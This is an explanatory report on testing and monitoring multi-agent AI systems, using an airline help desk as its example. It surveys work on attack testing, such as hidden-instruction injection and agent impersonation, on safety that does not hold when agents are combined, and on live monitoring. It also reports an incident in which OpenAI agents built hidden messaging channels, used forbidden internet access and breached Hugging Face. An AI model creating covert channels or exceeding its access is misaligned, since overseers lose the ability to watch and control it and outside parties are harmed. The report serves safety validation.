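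Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply a classic theorem from computer science to agents that write and run their own programs. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it does the same thing as a given dangerous program, because endlessly many programs can behave the same way. A gate that allows only a few listed tools avoids this problem because it doesn't have to recognise disguised programs, but it also blocks harmless programs that aren't on the list. The airline's help desk can probably accept that limit because it needs only a few tools, but a coding agent can't.

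These agents differed from an airline's customer-service agents. OpenAI gave them hacking tasks, used weaker safeguards than in its products, and ran a powerful, unreleased research model. Some tasks may have had no solution. We therefore cannot use the incident to estimate how often customer-service agents create hidden channels. But the behaviour was not limited to one evaluation, because OpenAI also saw rare cases during training in which agents without messaging tools found ways to communicate.

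The independent investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They did not verify OpenAI's separate account.

### Safe agents in an unsafe system

Even if every action passes a check, the rules may not cover all the hazards, especially when developers write and test the rules one agent at a time. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They identify six ways in which a system of agents controlled by a single organisation can fail. The airline examples in the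 table are illustrations.

| Failure | Airline example |
|---|---|
| One agent's error spreads to others | The FAQ agent misreads a fare rule, and the refund agent pays according to it |
| Agents lose or misinterpret information | "My return flight" becomes the outbound flight in a handoff |
| Similar models share a weakness | The refund agent and the agent checking it both misread the same date |
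| Agents agree instead of checking | Three agents accept a fourth agent's false claim that a flight is cancelled |
| An agent misjudges what another knows | Triage assumes that the seat-booking agent knows a passenger uses a wheelchair |
| Agents' separate goals conflict | One agent sells every seat while another needs free seats for stranded passengers |

Several of these begin with an agent's mistake, so they don't quite show that faultless agents can form an unsafe system. Spera (2026) proves this formally in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, without assuming any mistake. Suppose one airline agent can read travel dates to send reminders, and another can read home addresses to return lost luggage. Together they can work out which homes will be empty next week, though neither could alone.

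Spera writes $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ for everything that a system can reach if it starts with the abilities in $A$. In this example,

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{\text{dates}\}) = \{\text{dates}\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{\text{addresses}\}) = \{\text{addresses}\},$$

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{\text{dates}, \text{addresses}\}) = \{\text{dates}, \text{addresses}, \text{list of empty homes}\}.$$

A program can calculate these sets from rules such as "dates and addresses together give a list of empty homes". It applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the results and repeats until nothing new appears. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, a system that starts with two abilities reaches all 12 after five rounds.

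A developer can run this calculation before connecting a new agent, but it finds the list of empty homes only if somebody has written the rule that produces it. Spera acknowledges that computer security experts have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several abilities at once. Combinations are therefore common, but this figure doesn't measure how many are dangerous.

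Components that each work correctly can also produce a misleading result together, even if no secrets are exposed. The experts whom Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed described systems that choose hospitals for a clinical trial. One component may correctly extract the trial's requirements, and another may correctly retrieve each hospital's past recruitment figures. The final ranking can still be wrong if the handoff leaves out the hospitals' current capacity.

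Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whole systems in *TrinityGuard*. They had a program generate 300 multi-agent workflows for work such as coding, research and scheduling, then subjected them to 20 types of attack. Eight targeted single agents, such as by inserting hidden instructions. Six targeted communication between agents, such as by impersonating a trusted agent. Six tested the whole system, such as whether one failure would spread. A language model judged the results, and the pass rate is the share of tests in which it found no violation.

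Wang and colleagues also tested four example systems, including a travel planner and a research assistant. The last column adds up their results.

| Target of the tests | 300 generated workflows | Four example systems |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 6.8% passed | 24 of 168 passed (14.3%) |
| Communication between agents | 13.2% passed | 20 of 160 passed (12.5%) |
| Whole system | 1.3% passed | 3 of 152 passed (2.0%) |

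The single agents also failed most of their tests, so the low system-level rates, though alarming, don't show that safe agents formed unsafe systems. The attacks also differed between levels, so the system-level tests may have been harder. A direct test would start with agents that pass on their own and measure how often the combined system fails.

Wang and colleagues leave a systematic study of the judge's accuracy to future work. Their written analysis also reports much higher pass rates for two of the six system-level risks, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.3%. If the six risks count equally, none can have a pass rate above about 8%. The results come from systems under attack, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary request causes harm.

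The practical response to this objection is to write rules for combinations and test the whole system. The airline could forbid any agent from receiving both travel dates and home addresses, and enforce this when agents exchange data. Red-teaming and reports of past incidents can suggest other rules, but nobody can show that the list is complete.

### Changes in use, models and prompts

Even a complete set of rules leaves the question of whether the tests represent real use. Franco and Gershenson show how hard it is to settle this by testing alone. They consider an agent whose context (its input and the results of its earlier actions) holds up to $L$ entries, each with one of $B+1$ values. In the worst case, a tester who can only observe the agent's behaviour must try

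$$(B+1)^L + L - 1$$

contexts to be certain that it is safe. With two possible values, this is 1,033 contexts for ten entries and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. For the proof, they construct a safe agent that visits all these contexts. If the tester skips one, the results would be the same for an agent that does something dangerous only there.

This rules out certainty for every possible agent, but the airline needs only a low failure rate. It can estimate that rate from a sample of test requests, as long as they resemble the ones passengers will send.

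Suppose 95% of the test requests concern one passenger and 5% concern a group. The help desk fails on 0.1% of the individual requests and 4% of the group requests. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 4\% \approx 0.3\%.$$

If group requests rise to 30% during the holidays, the rate becomes about 1.3%, even though the system hasn't changed. An airline that recorded separate rates for each type of request can calculate this in advance, except for types that were missing from the tests.

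The system itself can also change when a provider updates the model or a developer edits a prompt, so Badagi and colleagues recommend repeating tests continuously as well as before each release. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) found little research on this problem. Of the 262 papers it reviewed, 105 mainly concerned agents' behaviour and only 14 concerned whether a validation stays valid over time.

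Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing, where each stage lets a system's mistakes do only a little more harm than the one before. The airline could begin with simulated passengers, then let the help desk answer real requests while staff approve every change. After that, it could let the system change seats on its own but keep refunds under human control. At each stage, the airline may find requests that its earlier tests left out.

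After release, the airline can run its contract checks on live traffic. Suppose the help desk handles 1,400 requests a week and breaks a contract in 0.1% of them, an average of 1.4 failures a week. If a model update raises the rate to 1%, the average becomes 14. An alarm set to sound at seven or more failures in a week would almost always sound in the first week after the update. If failures are independent, it would sound by mistake about once in 1,600 weeks.

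This alarm works only for failures that the checks detect. Wang and colleagues use the same judging rules before release and on live traffic, so a type of failure that the judge misses in testing will probably be missed in live use too. False advice also needs separate monitoring, such as staff review of a random sample of replies.

Somebody must also act on what the monitors find. In late May 2026, an internal OpenAI team noticed activity on the message board and forbidden internet access. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these findings were. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the internal alert that led OpenAI to the cause came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have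 led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them.

The airline can test its live monitor with a known violation, as it would test a release check. It can also measure how long a responsible person takes to stop the affected agent, since an alert helps only if someone understands it.

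### How validation schemes combine the evidence

Several groups have proposed schemes for combining tests of components, workflows and whole systems. Badagi and colleagues at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks arrange the tests in five layers. To see how the layers differ, suppose the hotel agent in a travel-booking system books the wrong nights because the planning agent did not pass on the flight dates.

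- Layer 0 tests ordinary code without calling a model. The flight and hotel services return correctly formatted dates, so they pass.
- Layer 1 tests single components. The flight-search prompt interprets dates correctly, so it passes.
- Layer 2 tests one agent on a complete task. The hotel agent books the right nights when it receives the dates, so it passes.
- Layer 3 tests handoffs and orchestration. It finds the missing dates.
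- Layer 4 tests the final result. It finds a hotel booking for the wrong nights, but not the cause.

Badagi and colleagues advise catching each fault in the lowest layer that can detect it, because tests at higher layers require more resources and reveal less about its cause. They define "orchestration correctness" as the orchestrator sending each subtask to the right agent, with the right scope and in the right order. This is narrower than the sense used in most of the tests described earlier.

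Burugupalli and colleagues, most of whom work for AstraZeneca, IQVIA and Nvidia, propose VITAL, a four-stage scheme for AI systems used in drug development. A company first describes the system's purpose and risks, then sets up basic controls, tests the agents' behaviour and documents the evidence. It needs more evidence if the system acts with little supervision, if its actions are hard to reverse or trace, or if they could harm patients. For example, a tool that summarises research would need less testing than one that changes how a trial recruits patients.

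These two schemes could work together, since the layers help a tester locate faults and VITAL helps a company decide how much testing each use requires. Mirto and colleagues add time as a separate dimension by including monitoring and new evidence after release.

The schemes differ in what they offer:

| Source | Evidence it combines | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Badagi and colleagues | Code, components, agents, workflows and outcomes | A structure and indicators to measure, such as the share of correct handoffs |
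| Burugupalli and colleagues | Intended use, controls, behaviour and records | A structure, drawn from 113 sources and 18 interviews and applied to four types of work |
| Mirto and colleagues | Behaviour, safety, time, regulation and interaction between agents | Counts of published papers and a research agenda |
| Reid and colleagues | Simulations, data from use, comparisons and red-teaming | Techniques for analysing risks |
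| Wang and colleagues | Single agents, communication and whole systems | Measured pass rates under attack |

Only Wang and colleagues measured how working systems behaved. The other schemes may be sensible, but they don't show how many more faults a layered approach would find than a simpler one. Mirto and colleagues constructed their case studies as illustrations, and a single reviewer selected the papers they drew on.

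The conclusion also depends on how a scheme combines its results. Wang and colleagues average results across the three levels. Research workflows averaged 7.8% and question-answering workflows 6.9%, even though the research workflows passed none of the system-level tests and the question-answering workflows passed 2.7%. A safety claim should require a minimum result at each level, as a mandatory gate does, so that better results for single agents can't make up for failures of the whole system.

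### What official bodies ask for

Burugupalli and colleagues compared standards and guidance relevant to drug development, including the EU AI Act and principles from the US and European medicines regulators. These documents broadly agree on matching controls to risk, monitoring systems in use, managing changes and keeping records that an auditor can follow. However, Burugupalli and colleagues found no minimum requirements for reconstructing an agent's run, securing handoffs or controlling changes to the orchestration.

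Medical devices have stricter rules in some respects. Mirto and colleagues note that EU law requires manufacturers to monitor devices after sale and keep detailed documentation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on planned changes to devices that use AI, but its broader guidance on managing the AI software over its lifetime is still a draft. Manufacturers could use traces and workflow tests to help meet these expectations, but Mirto and colleagues find that technical research does not yet explain how.

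In a report supported by the Australian government's industry department, Reid and colleagues state that analysing single agents can't ensure the safety of a multi-agent system. Their report comes closest to an official call for evidence about whole workflows, but it is guidance rather than a legal requirement. The two reviews of existing rules concentrate on medicine, so regulators of banks, airlines or other industries may have requirements that neither covers.
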